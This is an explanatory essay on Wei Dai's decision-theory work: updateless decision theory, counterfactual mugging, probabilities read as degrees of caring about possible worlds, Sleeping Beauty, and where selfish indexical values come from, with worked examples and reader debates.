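# Wei Dai on what probabilities mean and where selfish values come from

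## The two questions and the decision theory behind them

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who has written about probability, choice and personal identity on internet mailing lists since the late 1990s and on the forum LessWrong since 2009. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, Dai's main contribution is updateless decision theory (UDT). Throughout this work, Dai asks what probabilities mean and where selfish values come from.

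One of the two questions is what probabilities mean. An agent acting under uncertainty weighs each outcome by its probability, which most people take to measure belief about how things really are. Dai has come to suspect that it instead measures how much the agent cares about each way things could be. Philosophers have long disputed what probability statements mean, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) records, but few have looked for the answer in the agent's values.

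Dai's other question is how selfish preferences arise, and whether an agent that examined them carefully would keep them. Nearly everyone cares more about their own welfare than about a stranger's, yet nobody is born with a description of themselves that they could use to identify whom to favour.

Both questions raise the same practical problem. An agent whose weights or values change with what it observes may later act against the plan it now thinks best.

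### Worlds, weights and places within a world

Decision theorists start from possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that the whole history of the universe could go. The agent gives each world w a weight p(w), and the weights add up to one. The weights that it holds before it has observed anything are its prior. A utility function U(a,w) then scores how good world w is if the agent takes action a, and the expected utility of the action is the weighted sum over all worlds:

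EU(a) = Σ p(w)·U(a,w)

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.3 to the worlds where it rains, and scores a soaking at −10 and carrying an umbrella at −1. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Carrying it has an expected utility of −1, whatever the weather, so the person should carry it.

An agent normally learns from observations by Bayesian updating. It drops every world that conflicts with what it has seen and scales up the weights of the rest until they again add up to one. For example, if someone draws balls one at a time, without putting them back, from an urn with five red and five white balls, the colours can come out in 252 equally likely orders. If the first ball is red, 126 of these orders remain. The second ball is also red in 56 of them, so its probability of being red is 56/126, or 4/9.

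Someone who knows which world is real, and everything else about it, may still not know who, where or when they are within it. This is called indexical uncertainty. For example, a hiker can have a perfect map of a valley and not know which of its two identical bridges she is standing on. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation, constantly has to deal with this uncertainty.

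Values can also be indexical. Suppose two commuters each want the last seat on the bus. They agree on every fact, and both would say "I want to sit down", but that wish favours a different history depending on who holds it. A wish that the older commuter should sit favours the same history whoever holds it.

### Dai's first answer to anthropic reasoning

Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to join a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai proposed topics including a reasonable prior for "the universe that I am in". If all possible universes exist, a probability has to concern which of the many observers one is, rather than which single world is real, so observers or their experiences need weights. A year later Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, assumed that two computers independently running the same conscious program should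 contribute twice as much weight as one. Dai then asked about a harder case, in which the second computer merely copies the first one's state after every operation.

These discussions produced a theory called UDASSA. Hal Finney, another member of the list, set out its two parts in *Summary of UDASSA*. The first, the universal distribution (UD), gives each pattern of information a weight. This weight is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, outputs the pattern when given a random string of bits as its program. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it at random, so the weight is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. The second part, the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), is that one should regard one's present moment of consciousness as a random draw from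 all such moments, with higher-weight moments more likely to be drawn.

Finney expected most of the weight of a human experience to come from two-part programs, in which the first part generates a universe and the second finds the observer in it. If the parts take n and m bits, the experience gets a weight of about 2^(−(n+m)). An observer who takes ten more bits to locate than a neighbour therefore has about a thousandth of the neighbour's weight. It is hard to believe that two people in the same street differ this much, though the theory does cover both "which world?" and "which observer?" with a single rule.

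Dai turned against it in two messages from September 2007, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* (Dai, 2019). In the first, a mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. You must guess whether it landed on 0, and if you guess correctly, he will support your family. But if it landed on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they all give the same answer.

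The one world with a 0 holds 91 copies of you, and the nine other worlds hold one each, so by the self-selection assumption you should be 91 per cent confident of a 0. Yet answering "no" saves your family in nine worlds out of ten. Dai would answer "no", because the number of copies makes no difference to the family and the decision should weight outcomes rather than observers.

One reader of the repost replied that 91 per cent may be a good probability, as long as one remembers that the family gets paid once per world, not once per copy. Another doubted the figure, arguing that singling out one copy among 91 takes about six and a half extra bits of program, which cancels the effect of their number and brings the probability back to one in ten. The second reply may defend the universal distribution against this example. The first does not undermine Dai's point, because the agent can choose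 correctly without working out how likely it is to be one observer or another.

In the second message, Dai criticized the universal distribution. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, each with its own distribution, and Dai could find no reason to single one out. Computable structures are also only a small part of mathematics, and an agent that gave the rest no weight could never learn that it was wrong. Dai added that if observers aren't sampled, nobody needs an objective set of weights, and the weights may express how much one cares about the outcomes. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* quotes a 2011 comment in which Dai said of the theory, "I gave it up in favor of UDT".

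### Counterfactual mugging

In the die example, an agent chooses well without assigning a probability to being this or that observer. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009) raises a problem for updating itself. Omega, a being that never lies and reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear of the game after the coin has come up tails, and you will never play again.

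Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

EU(pay on tails) = ½·10,000 − ½·100 = $4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = ½·0 − ½·0 = $0

An agent that updates on tails gives the heads world a weight of zero, so paying is worth −$100, refusing is worth $0, and the agent refuses. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* lists both leading decision theories as failing here. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they would be evidence for. Followers of either would see the value of agreeing in advance to pay but would still refuse when Omega asked.

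An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by its own standards, it would not change its values or its way of deciding. The updating agent in this case is not. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would calculate that the version that pays is worth $4,950 more, so it would accept the rewrite at any price below that. An agent that already pays has no such reason to change. According to LessWrong, this matters for anyone building an AI system, because an inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

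Many of Nesov's readers were not persuaded, because the coin has already landed, the $10,000 is out of reach and the $100 is real. The argument from reflective consistency does not quite answer them. It shows that someone who refuses to pay would earlier have wished to be a person who pays, but they can accept this and still ask why the earlier wish should bind them now. One reader asked why anyone would use an old prior instead of their current beliefs.

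Another reader invented a rival being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting the rival and 1 − q that of meeting Omega. Paying is worth (1 − q) × 4,950 and refusing is worth q × 10,000, so paying is better only while q is below about 0.33. The advice to pay Omega therefore depends on the weights the agent held before either being appeared, so it matters what those weights are.

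### How updateless decision theory works

Dai published the theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, before it had its present name. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, a program S. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.

The world is also a program, and it calls S, possibly in several places. For instance, it may call S once for the agent itself and once inside a predictor's simulation of the agent. Since S always gives the same output for the same input, choosing Y fixes S's output in all of those places, along with the output of any other program that is logically equivalent to S.

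The agent does not know which program its world is, so it keeps a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and has preferences about how each should run. If what it wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, these preferences reduce to a weight for each world and a utility for each history. When the input arrives, the agent works out how all the worlds would run for each output it could return, without setting any world's weight to zero, and returns the output with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

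Dai worked through the mugging by this method, giving the agent an opening balance of $100. If the agent pays on tails, it ends with nothing in that world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. The difference is the same $4,950, and it does not change when the agent learns how the coin fell. Omega does not have to be infallible either. If a policy of paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by d, it gains ½·$10,000·d and costs ½·$100, so paying is better whenever d is above one percentage point.

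In ordinary cases the method gives the same results as Bayesian updating. Dai showed this with the urn, using an agent that must state the probability of red before each draw and earns a score for accuracy. Its answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the 126 orders that begin with red. The agent still considers the other 126, but they add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect which is best. The best answer is 4/9, as before. Updating goes wrong only when a choice also affects worlds that the agent's observations appear to exclude, as it does through Omega's prediction.

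The first version had a flaw, which Dai repaired in 2010. Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if they pick different letters, A or B, without talking. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either letter. The repaired version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete policy before looking at the input, such as "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2", and then follows it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

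EU(f) = Σ M(f,E)·U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the worlds could run and M(f,E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f. It picks the mapping with the highest total and, on receiving X, returns f(X). One large gap remains in both versions. The agent needs some way to estimate the logical consequences of its own output, and Dai filled that place with an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module.

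The formula has no term for "me". U scores whole histories, and the agent's position enters only as part of the input X. The agent therefore doesn't need to assign a probability to being one copy or another, which is why UDT is relevant to Sleeping Beauty, the standard puzzle about a person who cannot tell which of several awakenings she is having. It also means that the formula can't represent the commuter's wish for the seat unless the utility function already contains a description of that particular commuter.

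### The posts from 2009 to 2024

Dai took up the two questions over the following fifteen years. He had already asked in June 2009, two months before the post on UDT, whether a basic axiom of expected utility theory still holds for an agent that does not know which copy of itself it is. That December, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he compared four readings of the weights on possible worlds and leaned towards the one in which they measure how much an agent cares about each world. In 2011, *Where do selfish values come from?* described three designs for a selfish agent. Agents built to two of these designs refuse to pay in the mugging.

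By September 2023 Dai had come to doubt "whether UDT is even on the right track". He wrote this in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, which lists seven open problems, including both questions. Indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values, but humans seem to have them. UDT also turns rival approaches to anthropic reasoning into rival preferences, and Dai did not know whether that was correct or where such preferences would come from. He returned to these problems in comments on LessWrong in March 2024.

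## Probabilities as degrees of caring about possible worlds

The expected utility formula assigns a weight to every possible world but doesn't specify what the weight measures. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai described four answers, all of which he had considered or held at some point, and found problems with each.

### Four readings of a weight

The mainstream reading is that only one possible world is real, and the weights measure belief about which one it is. Dai objected that it seems arbitrary for this world to be the real one. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would also have to be very lucky to exist. And since we know nothing about what made one world real, we have no basis for choosing the weights.

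Alternatively, all possible worlds are real, and the weights measure belief about which of them I am in. But before I have observed anything, I have no more reason to expect one world than another. This suggests equal weights, which are impossible if there is, say, one world for every whole number. The weights have to add up to one, but equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

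Some of Dai's readers defended equal weights. One suggested giving the same weight to every arrangement of the smallest physical parts, so that a biased coin favours heads because more arrangements lead to heads. This works only if the number of arrangements is finite, and an agent that has observed nothing cannot know that it is. Others suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range, but then the result depends on how one labels the worlds. If each world is labelled with a number x between 0 and 1, spreading the weight evenly over x puts half of it below x = ½, while spreading it evenly over x² puts only a quarter there.

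Worlds may also differ in how real they are, and the weights may measure this. Some people call this degree of reality "measure" or "reality fluid". One way to picture it is as an endless collection of universal Turing machines, each running a random program. A history that a short program can produce runs on more of the machines, and in that sense is more real. Dai again objected that it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and that we know nothing about the process that would make them so.

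Finally, all possible worlds may be real, with the weights measuring how much an agent cares about each one. This fits decision theory, which multiplies each probability by a utility, since utilities already measure how much things matter to the agent. Caring more about some worlds than others still seems arbitrary, but Dai thought this might be less of a problem because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

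### Why every prior looks arbitrary

Dai's main argument for the caring reading starts from the claim that a prior must express total ignorance, because an agent has it before observing anything. But any particular set of weights contains information. The universal distribution, for example, contains information about the universal Turing machine used to define it, and an agent that has observed nothing has no way to get that information.

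Dai argued that this problem remains even if evolution has built useful expectations into our genes, so that we know something before we observe anything. If we can trust those expectations, it is because natural selection works roughly like Bayesian updating, with our inborn prior as its result. That process must itself have started from a prior, which again should have expressed total ignorance.

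Dai therefore leaned toward the caring reading because he considered it "the most tolerant of arbitrariness". Preferring jazz to opera for no reason is not a mistake, as believing something for no reason would be. The reading also suits updateless decision theory because the theory never changes its weights in response to evidence, which is normal for values but would be odd for beliefs.

Dai admitted that this adds another hard problem about values, one that may never be solved. In the comments he said that choosing the weights would become a job for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function. When a reader asked how anyone could argue about what to prefer, Dai answered that he did not know what many of his preferences should be, and could only find out by listening to arguments. If moral arguments can show that some weights are better than others, we are not free to have any weights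 we like, even though the caring reading first appears to allow it.

The argument also depends on the claim that a prior must express total ignorance. Many Bayesians would say that a prior is just whatever degrees of belief a person happens to start with. If they are right, arbitrary beliefs are no worse than arbitrary values, and interpreting probabilities as degrees of caring loses its main advantage.

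### Why choices cannot separate caring from belief

Watching what an agent does can't settle which reading is right, because the same choices always fit both. Suppose there are two worlds and two possible acts, A and B. The table describes one agent in two ways. Each pair of numbers is for the first and second worlds, in that order.

| Weights | Payoffs of A | Payoffs of B | Score of A | Score of B |
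|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 10, 0 | 0, 30 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 16, 0 | 0, 12 | 8 | 6 |

In the top row, the agent finds the first world four times as likely as the second. In the bottom row, it finds them equally likely, but a given payoff matters four times as much to it in the first world. Payoffs there have gone up by a factor of 1.6, and payoffs in the second world have shrunk by a factor of 0.4. The agent chooses A either way. The same trick works for any weights p and q, as long as q is not zero anywhere that p is positive:

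p(w)·U(a,w) = q(w)·[p(w)/q(w)]·U(a,w)

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Money may be worth more or less to someone when they are ill than when they are healthy, so their choice of health insurance reflects both how likely they think illness is and how much money would matter to them if they were ill. Leonard Savage's theorem derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences, but only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proves that without this assumption, different sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and even disagree about which of two events is more likely.

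The paper contrasts constructivists, who think probabilities are only a way of describing preferences, with realists, who think degrees of belief are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. The two rows of the table are equivalent for constructivists, but realists think at most one can be right. If realists are right, we can look beyond choices to how these states respond to evidence. This supports Dai's view for UDT, whose weights do not respond to evidence at all, but counts against it for ordinary people, whose expectations change constantly with what they see.

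A reader asked Dai why the interpretation matters if it makes no difference to behaviour. Dai replied that different interpretations suggest different ways of looking for the right prior and different approaches to decision theory.

### How an agent with fixed weights appears to learn

Another reader was attracted to the idea that probabilities are degrees of caring, but worried that the tendency of coins to come up heads about half the time might then no longer mean anything.

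It would still guide action. Suppose an agent has observed O and must choose an act a. Its expected utility has two parts:

EU(a) = Σ p(w)·U(a,w) over worlds containing O + Σ p(w)·U(a,w) over all other worlds

Usually, the act affects only worlds where O happens, so the second sum is the same for every act and can be ignored, like the excluded orders in the urn example. Dividing the first sum by the total weight of the worlds containing O turns its weights into the usual updated probabilities without changing which act is best. The agent therefore acts as if it had learned from O, although it cares about each world as much as before.

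For example, suppose an agent cares equally about worlds where a coin is fair and worlds where it lands heads 90 per cent of the time. It sees five heads and five tails in ten tosses. That exact sequence has a probability of about 0.00098 if the coin is fair and 0.0000059 if it is biased. Among the worlds that the agent's next bet can affect, the fair-coin worlds therefore have about 165 times as much weight as the biased-coin worlds, so the agent bets as if the chance of heads were about 0.502.

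This works because the agent already cared about worlds where coins behave regularly. If it cared equally about every possible sequence of heads and tails, it would still bet at even odds after a hundred heads in a row. An agent that believed every sequence was equally likely would do the same, so this weakness isn't specific to treating probabilities as degrees of caring.

Suppose a coin lands tails, and an altruist still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. She is almost certain that it landed tails in her own world, and one commenter asked what this certainty measures. The commenter suggested that a probability combines how much one cares about a world with how much one can influence it. This fits the formula, because the altruist still cares about the heads worlds but nothing she does now can help them.

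The imitation of learning fails when an act affects worlds without O, as in the counterfactual mugging, or when the value of what happens in one world depends on what happens in others. Suppose someone wants a species of bird to survive in at least one possible world. If she learns that it is dying out here, she can't ignore the worlds that her observation excludes, because whether the species is worth saving here depends on whether it survives there.

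### Why not care only about pleasant worlds?

The sharpest objection in the comments was that treating probabilities as degrees of caring permits wishful thinking, because if no single world is the real one, people could choose weights that favour worlds where everything turns out well. Some possible worlds contain a god, so one reader asked whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste.

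Dai answered that thinking something does not make it so, because the right decisions still depend on one's preferences in a lawful way. Another answer in the thread was that people do not rewrite their utility functions to give everything infinite utility either. The reason is that an agent judges a change to its weights by the weights it already has. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to worlds with a flood and 0.1 to worlds without one. Building a wall would lower her utility by 1 but prevent a flood from lowering it by 10. Building the wall scores −1, and not building it scores 0.9 × (−10) = −9. A pill that made her care only about the dry worlds would stop her building, so she should refuse it, because by her present weights taking it would lower her score from −1 to −9.

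The reader was not satisfied, and asked why he should worry about the difficult worlds when there are infinitely many where he wins by default. The formula implies an answer that nobody in the thread gave. Worlds where things go well whatever he does add the same amount to every option, so his choice depends only on the worlds where his actions matter. But this does not answer the reader's stranger examples, such as worlds where people succeed in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red paint. His actions do matter in those worlds, so only a low weight can stop them from affecting his choice.

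Dai then asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if a conclusive argument showed that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, he already cares more about simple worlds, where laws are regular and most tickets lose. The reader called this a good point but suggested another explanation. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which he took as evidence that he did not live in a world where it works. However, his memories are equally compatible with a world where wishing starts to work tomorrow. To dismiss that world, he needs to give it a low weight, whether the weight measures belief or caring.

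Dai's replies explain why someone with ordinary weights has no reason to adopt pleasant ones, but they give no argument against a person who has always cared only about dry worlds and never builds the wall. She is wrong about the world on the mainstream reading, but on the caring reading she has made no mistake by her own standards, and others can criticize her only on moral grounds.

### Caring about the branches of a quantum universe

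Philosophers of physics had already reached a similar idea. In quantum mechanics, each possible result of a measurement has a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule the result's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, every result happens, each in its own branch of the universe. An observer who knows this seems to have nothing to be uncertain about, so it is unclear what the probabilities could mean.

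Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposed that probabilities are the degrees to which a rational person cares about her future branches. Suppose you must decide whether to sign a form before someone measures a particle's spin. If you sign, your successor in the spin-up branch has to eat olives, which you hate, and your successor in the spin-down branch gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither eats anything. Score olives at −1, nothing at 0 and chocolate at 1. With weights of 0.3 for up and 0.7 for down, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so you should sign. You know which successor will get the chocolate, and the weights measure how much you care about each one. Lev Vaidman also defended this "caring measure". According to *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), it leads people to act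 as if the results were alternatives with objective probabilities.

Greaves's proposal differs from Dai's because its branches all belong to one physical universe, which is a single possible world in Dai's sense, and physics assigns a weight to each branch. No comparable weights exist for the whole range of possible worlds. One of Dai's readers pointed out that quantum mechanics is false in infinitely many of them. Another replied that the quantum weights still gave a little hope of an objective weighting of all worlds.

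Even with the numbers available, it is hard to say why anyone should care in proportion to them. Greaves argues that the seemingly fairer rule of caring equally about every branch makes no sense, because branches have no sharp boundaries and cannot be counted. David Deutsch and David Wallace had tried to derive the Born rule from axioms of rational choice. Greaves thinks that one of their assumptions, that a rational person does not mind how a measurement is carried out, is true but cannot be taken for granted as a premise. She therefore accepts the Born rule itself as more or less basic. On why it should bind us, she can offer only the evolutionary answer that people who neglected their high-weight successors left few descendants in high-weight branches. She recognizes that this would not persuade someone who did not care about weight to begin with.

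Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gave the caring measure "two cheers". He imagines losing a leg to a shark and heading to a clinic for a replacement, then learning that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is unhappy about this, and would be no happier if the other ward were in a branch with a very low weight. We normally ignore an unlikely harm because it probably won't happen to anyone, but in the Everett universe it certainly happens to someone. Price adds that a weighted sum always allows small gains for many to outweigh a terrible loss for one, which many people reject as unjust.

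His objection applies to Dai's reading too. If all possible worlds are real, the people in complicated worlds suffer as much as we do, and giving them less weight looks like discrimination. The mainstream reading avoids this problem because, under it, those people probably do not exist.

In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price also asks what could make one caring measure better than another. He imagines a "Heretic" who faces two branches with equal quantum weights but cares about them in the ratio of one to two. She prefers bets that pay in the second branch, and her preferences are consistent. In a universe with a single history, we could tell her that her weights do not match how often each result happens. Price argues that an Everettian cannot say this, because every result happens.

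Two other proposals are close to Dai's second option, on which probability is belief about which world I am in. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, point out that after a measurement, but before looking at the result, an observer does not know which branch she is in. They derive the Born rule for her beliefs at that moment from the principle that changes elsewhere in the environment should not affect those beliefs. But they too describe a bet made before the measurement as a way of distributing goods among one's successors. Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, goes further and treats each branch as a possible world in its own right, so that the branch weights are objective chances.

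### Kosoy and Dai on subjective priors

The question of arbitrariness came up again in 2023 in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, described how such agents might bargain with one another. Their priors can affect which one gets the better deal. Dai replied that the theory would need to say how to choose a prior, and that an answer like "it's subjective/arbitrary" would be "pretty unsatisfying".

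Kosoy thought the prior was clearly subjective, just as there is no uniquely correct universal Turing machine. No prior is best in every universe, because agents with a given prior tend to do well in the universes that prior weights most heavily. Still, she expected there to be a correct family of priors, in which any two priors μ and ν satisfy μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ for some constant C. She proposed that an AI system serving a user learn the user's prior, starting from some natural measure of complexity, and she expected different reasonable measures to give similar results.

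This narrows the choice, but C can be large. With enough evidence, agents whose priors belong to the same family usually come to agree, but their priors can still lead them to different choices in a decision they face only once. For example, paying Omega is the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting its rival, who rewards refusal, is below about 0.33. Two priors could put that probability at 0.1 and 0.6 and still satisfy Kosoy's condition with C = 6.

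In 2009, Dai favoured the caring reading because it allows arbitrary weights, yet he later found an arbitrary prior unsatisfying. The change is less surprising given that he had already counted the unsolved problem of values as a drawback. Elsewhere in the 2023 discussion, he said that calling anthropic reasoning a matter of preference does not settle it, because one must also show either which such preferences are objectively right or that none are. The same condition applies to the weights on possible worlds, and Dai has not claimed to meet it.

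## Sleeping Beauty and not knowing which observer you are

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who or where one is within a world. In *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai (2009) argued that the expected utility formula doesn't work for this kind of uncertainty, because it relies on an assumption that makes sense across possible worlds but not across places within one world.

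### The Axiom of Independence and the vaccine game

Under the Axiom of Independence, an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p. Here pA + (1−p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

If you would rather visit Rome than Oslo, you should also prefer a 30 per cent chance of Rome to a 30 per cent chance of Oslo, if you stay at home otherwise. If only one possible world is real, what would have happened in another can't make Rome less attractive. An agent can therefore score each world separately and add up the results.

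Places within a world are all real together, so what happens at one can affect what happens at another, or how much it matters. In a game Dai used to illustrate this, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

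Suppose exactly one vaccine works and you have no idea which. You and the copy think alike, so you both press the same button. If you press A, you both get vaccine A, and the chance of success is ½. The chance is also ½ if you press B. Button C gives one of you vaccine A and the other vaccine B, so it always succeeds. This calculation doesn't depend on the probability of being the original, so C would still be best if that probability were 0.9.

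Dai showed what goes wrong if we insist on using it. Let p be the probability of being the original, and let A and B now mean "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B". Independence then implies that you prefer pA + (1−p)A to pB + (1−p)A exactly when you prefer pA + (1−p)B to pB + (1−p)B. But if the copy gets vaccine A, you want the original to get B, and if the copy gets B, you want the original to get A. So you have the second preference but not the first, which violates independence. We could instead describe each outcome by what happens to both people, but then the outcome is the same whether you are the original or the copy, so p no longer affects the choice.

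LessWrong contributor cousin_it restated the problem as a game for two people in numbered rooms, who each win $100 if they press buttons for different numbers. Neither knows their own room number, but one button means "my room number", so both should press it. Cousin_it saw nothing puzzling in this. Dai agreed that game theory solves the game, but pointed out that the solution never uses the probability of being in a particular room, and asked what such probabilities mean.

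Another reader gave an example of physical interaction. You enter a room twice, and on the second visit you don't remember the first. Each press of button X pays $100 with probability p. Each press of Y pays $150 with the same probability, but Y can pay only once. Pressing X on both visits pays an average of 200p dollars, and pressing Y on both pays an average of 150(2p − p²) dollars. X is better when p is above ⅔, despite its smaller prize, because winning on the first press of Y makes the second press worthless.

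In March 2024 Dai partly withdrew the vaccine argument. A reader had pointed out that pressing C guarantees that the two people get different vaccines, so it is not a gamble between "we both get A" and "we both get B". Described that way, preferring C doesn't violate Independence. Dai replied that he had probably been assuming causal decision theory, under which you ignore that your copy will choose as you do. He now thought the game counted more against that theory than against Independence, though the point about physical interaction might still stand. The concession still gives the probability of being the original no role in the choice.

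### One half or one third?

Philosophers usually discuss such probabilities through the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

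"Halfers" answer ½, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" answer ⅓, because if the experiment ran a thousand times, there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of all awakenings would follow heads.

Two general rules give these answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world, then reasons as if she were picked at random from the observers in that world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were picked at random from all possible observers, which makes worlds with more observers more probable. In Sleeping Beauty, each awakening counts as an observer.

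| Rule | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each rule has an awkward result. If the experimenters wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, SSA makes Beauty ⅔ confident that a fair coin will land heads. SIA gives the 91 per cent confidence in Dai's example of the die and the 90 extra copies.

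According to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), most published positions are thirder. Halfers disagree about how confident Beauty should be in heads once she learns it is Monday. Followers of David Lewis say ⅔, while "double halfers" say ½. Ackermans argues against the Lewisians by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so she should still be ½ confident of heads. But part of that ½ is her confidence that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, and waking up rules that possibility out. If x is her dreaming confidence that it is Monday and the coin landed heads, her confidence in heads after waking is x/(x + ½), which is below ½ because x is below ½. If she considers both days equally likely and independent of the coin, x is ¼ and the answer is ⅓.

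A Lewisian can object that letting Beauty reason in her sleep changes the original case. Ackermans replies that the rules of probability also apply to agents that are never awake, such as teams of scientists. The argument does not rule out the view of double halfers, who reject the updating rule it uses.

### What Beauty should pay for a ticket

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asks how Beauty should bet rather than how confident she should be. He uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, Beauty's values, and the fact that identical people in identical situations make the same choice.

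The calculation is clearest in a version where nobody exists before the coin toss. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. It offers each person a ticket that costs x and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The one buyer loses x after heads, while the two buyers each gain 1 − x after tails.

Someone who adds up everyone's welfare counts both gains:

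½·(−x) + ½·2(1−x) = 1 − (3/2)x

This is positive as long as x is below ⅔. Someone who cares about average welfare counts the gain after tails only once:

½·(−x) + ½·(1−x) = ½ − x

She should pay no more than ½. The adder bets like a thirder and the averager bets like a halfer, though both use even odds for the coin in their calculations.

The averager's price also depends on whom else she cares about. Suppose she also cares about n bystanders who get no ticket. The gain after tails is then 2(1−x)/(2+n) per person and the loss after heads is x/(1+n), so her highest price is (2+2n)/(4+3n). This is 0.50 with no bystanders and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches ⅔ as n grows. SSA has a similar weakness, because its probabilities depend on which observers one counts as possible selves, and there is no obvious way to decide which to count.

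Dai had made the general point soon after publishing UDT, in *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher*. His example came from Nick Bostrom, who imagined physicists choosing between two theories, one implying a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists they needn't run an experiment, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely.

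Dai turned this into a decision about whether to run the experiment, which costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume the larger universe, but the smaller one is real, a power plant will eventually explode and kill someone. An agent using UDT does not update on its own existence, so it still treats the two theories as equally likely. But its choice occurs about a trillion times more often in the larger universe, so it must decide whether saving a dollar for each of a trillion people is worth one death. Dai wrote that UDT in this sense "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems".

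Someone could use this link to revise their morality in light of firm views about SIA, or to revise their beliefs in light of firm moral views. Dai had gone back and forth between the two approaches. One reader thought that morality should rest on beliefs about the world, never the reverse. Another complained that UDT leaves the whole question to an unspecified "preference". Dai answered that the link is still informative, because anyone with strong arguments for or against SIA is committed to certain preferences. A third reader agreed, noting that a person who accepts SIA and maximizes total utility must accept a 50 per cent chance of killing someone to save a dollar.

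### Dai and Armstrong on selfish agents

Unlike adders and averagers, who want the same things as their copies, selfish copies each want the money for themselves. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, argued that selfish copies should still bet like averagers. A selfish buyer loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, as in the averager's calculation, so she too should pay up to ½.

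Dai asked what happens if a selfish Beauty learns that she is in Room 1, where the machine puts the only person after heads and one of the two after tails. She can then buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads, at a price of x dollars. Armstrong worked out the most she would pay before and after learning her room. Before she knows, she can plan what to do if she turns out to be in Room 1. After heads she would gain 1 − x. After tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and never has to pay, so her expected loss is x/2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she would plan to buy if (1 − x) − x/2 is positive, which means x is below ⅔. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she would lose the full x after tails, so (1 − x) − x must be positive and her limit drops to ½.

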